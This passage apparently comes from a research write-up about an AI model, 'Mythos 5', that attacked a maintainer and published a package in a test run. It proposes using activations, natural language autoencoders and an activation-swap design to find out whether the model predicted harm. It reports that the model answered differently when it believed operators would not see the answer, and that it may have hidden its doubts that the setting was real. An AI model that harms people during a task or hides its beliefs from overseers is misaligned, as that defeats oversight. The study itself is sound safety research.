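The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 percent of ordinary answers, but in 27 percent when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't see. At least some of its answers were therefore poor measures of what it expected. Asking a question in the middle of the task is more informative than asking it elsewhere, but it can also interrupt the process the question is meant to measure.

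### What measuring activations would add

Activations could show whether the model was predicting harm when it chose to attack, without anyone asking a question that might prompt the prediction. Anthropic tried this on the run in which Mythos 5 published the package, using natural language autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how these work. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain much of the activation's information.

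At 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly said its environment was simulated. At 44 of these (19 percent), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that something was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express. The method can produce false descriptions because its training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful wording. Even a correct description, like a probe's output, doesn't show that the model used the information.

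To find out whether it did, an experimenter would have to edit the prediction of harm. Editing the text requires no access to the model's weights, lets anyone read exactly what changed, and results in activations the model produces naturally. But the model can also read the edit and doubt or dispute it, and in its reasoning Mythos 5 did discuss the contradictions in its edited summary. A text edit may also change more than the prediction of harm, as the added sentence did in the GPT-4 translation example.

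Combining the two methods could explain why the prohibition worked when the 16 factual edits had not. The prohibition included an order not to attack, but it also repeated that the maintainer was real, so it may have worked as an order or by strengthening the model's prediction of harm. The experimenter could record the activations that carry this prediction with and without the prohibition, then swap them.

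| Text the model reads | Prediction of harm in the activations | If the prohibition works as an order | If it works through predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prohibition | Unchanged | Attacks | Attacks |
| Prohibition | Free to change | Stops | Stops |
| Prohibition | Held at its value without the prohibition | Stops | Attacks |
| No prohibition | Set to its value with the prohibition | Attacks | Stops |

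The experimenter would first need a probe that distinguishes "this will harm a real person" from "this is forbidden". Its training examples should include permitted actions that hurt someone and forbidden ones that hurt nobody. The edit would also have to last, because within a single run Mythos 5 went back to calling the maintainer simulated.
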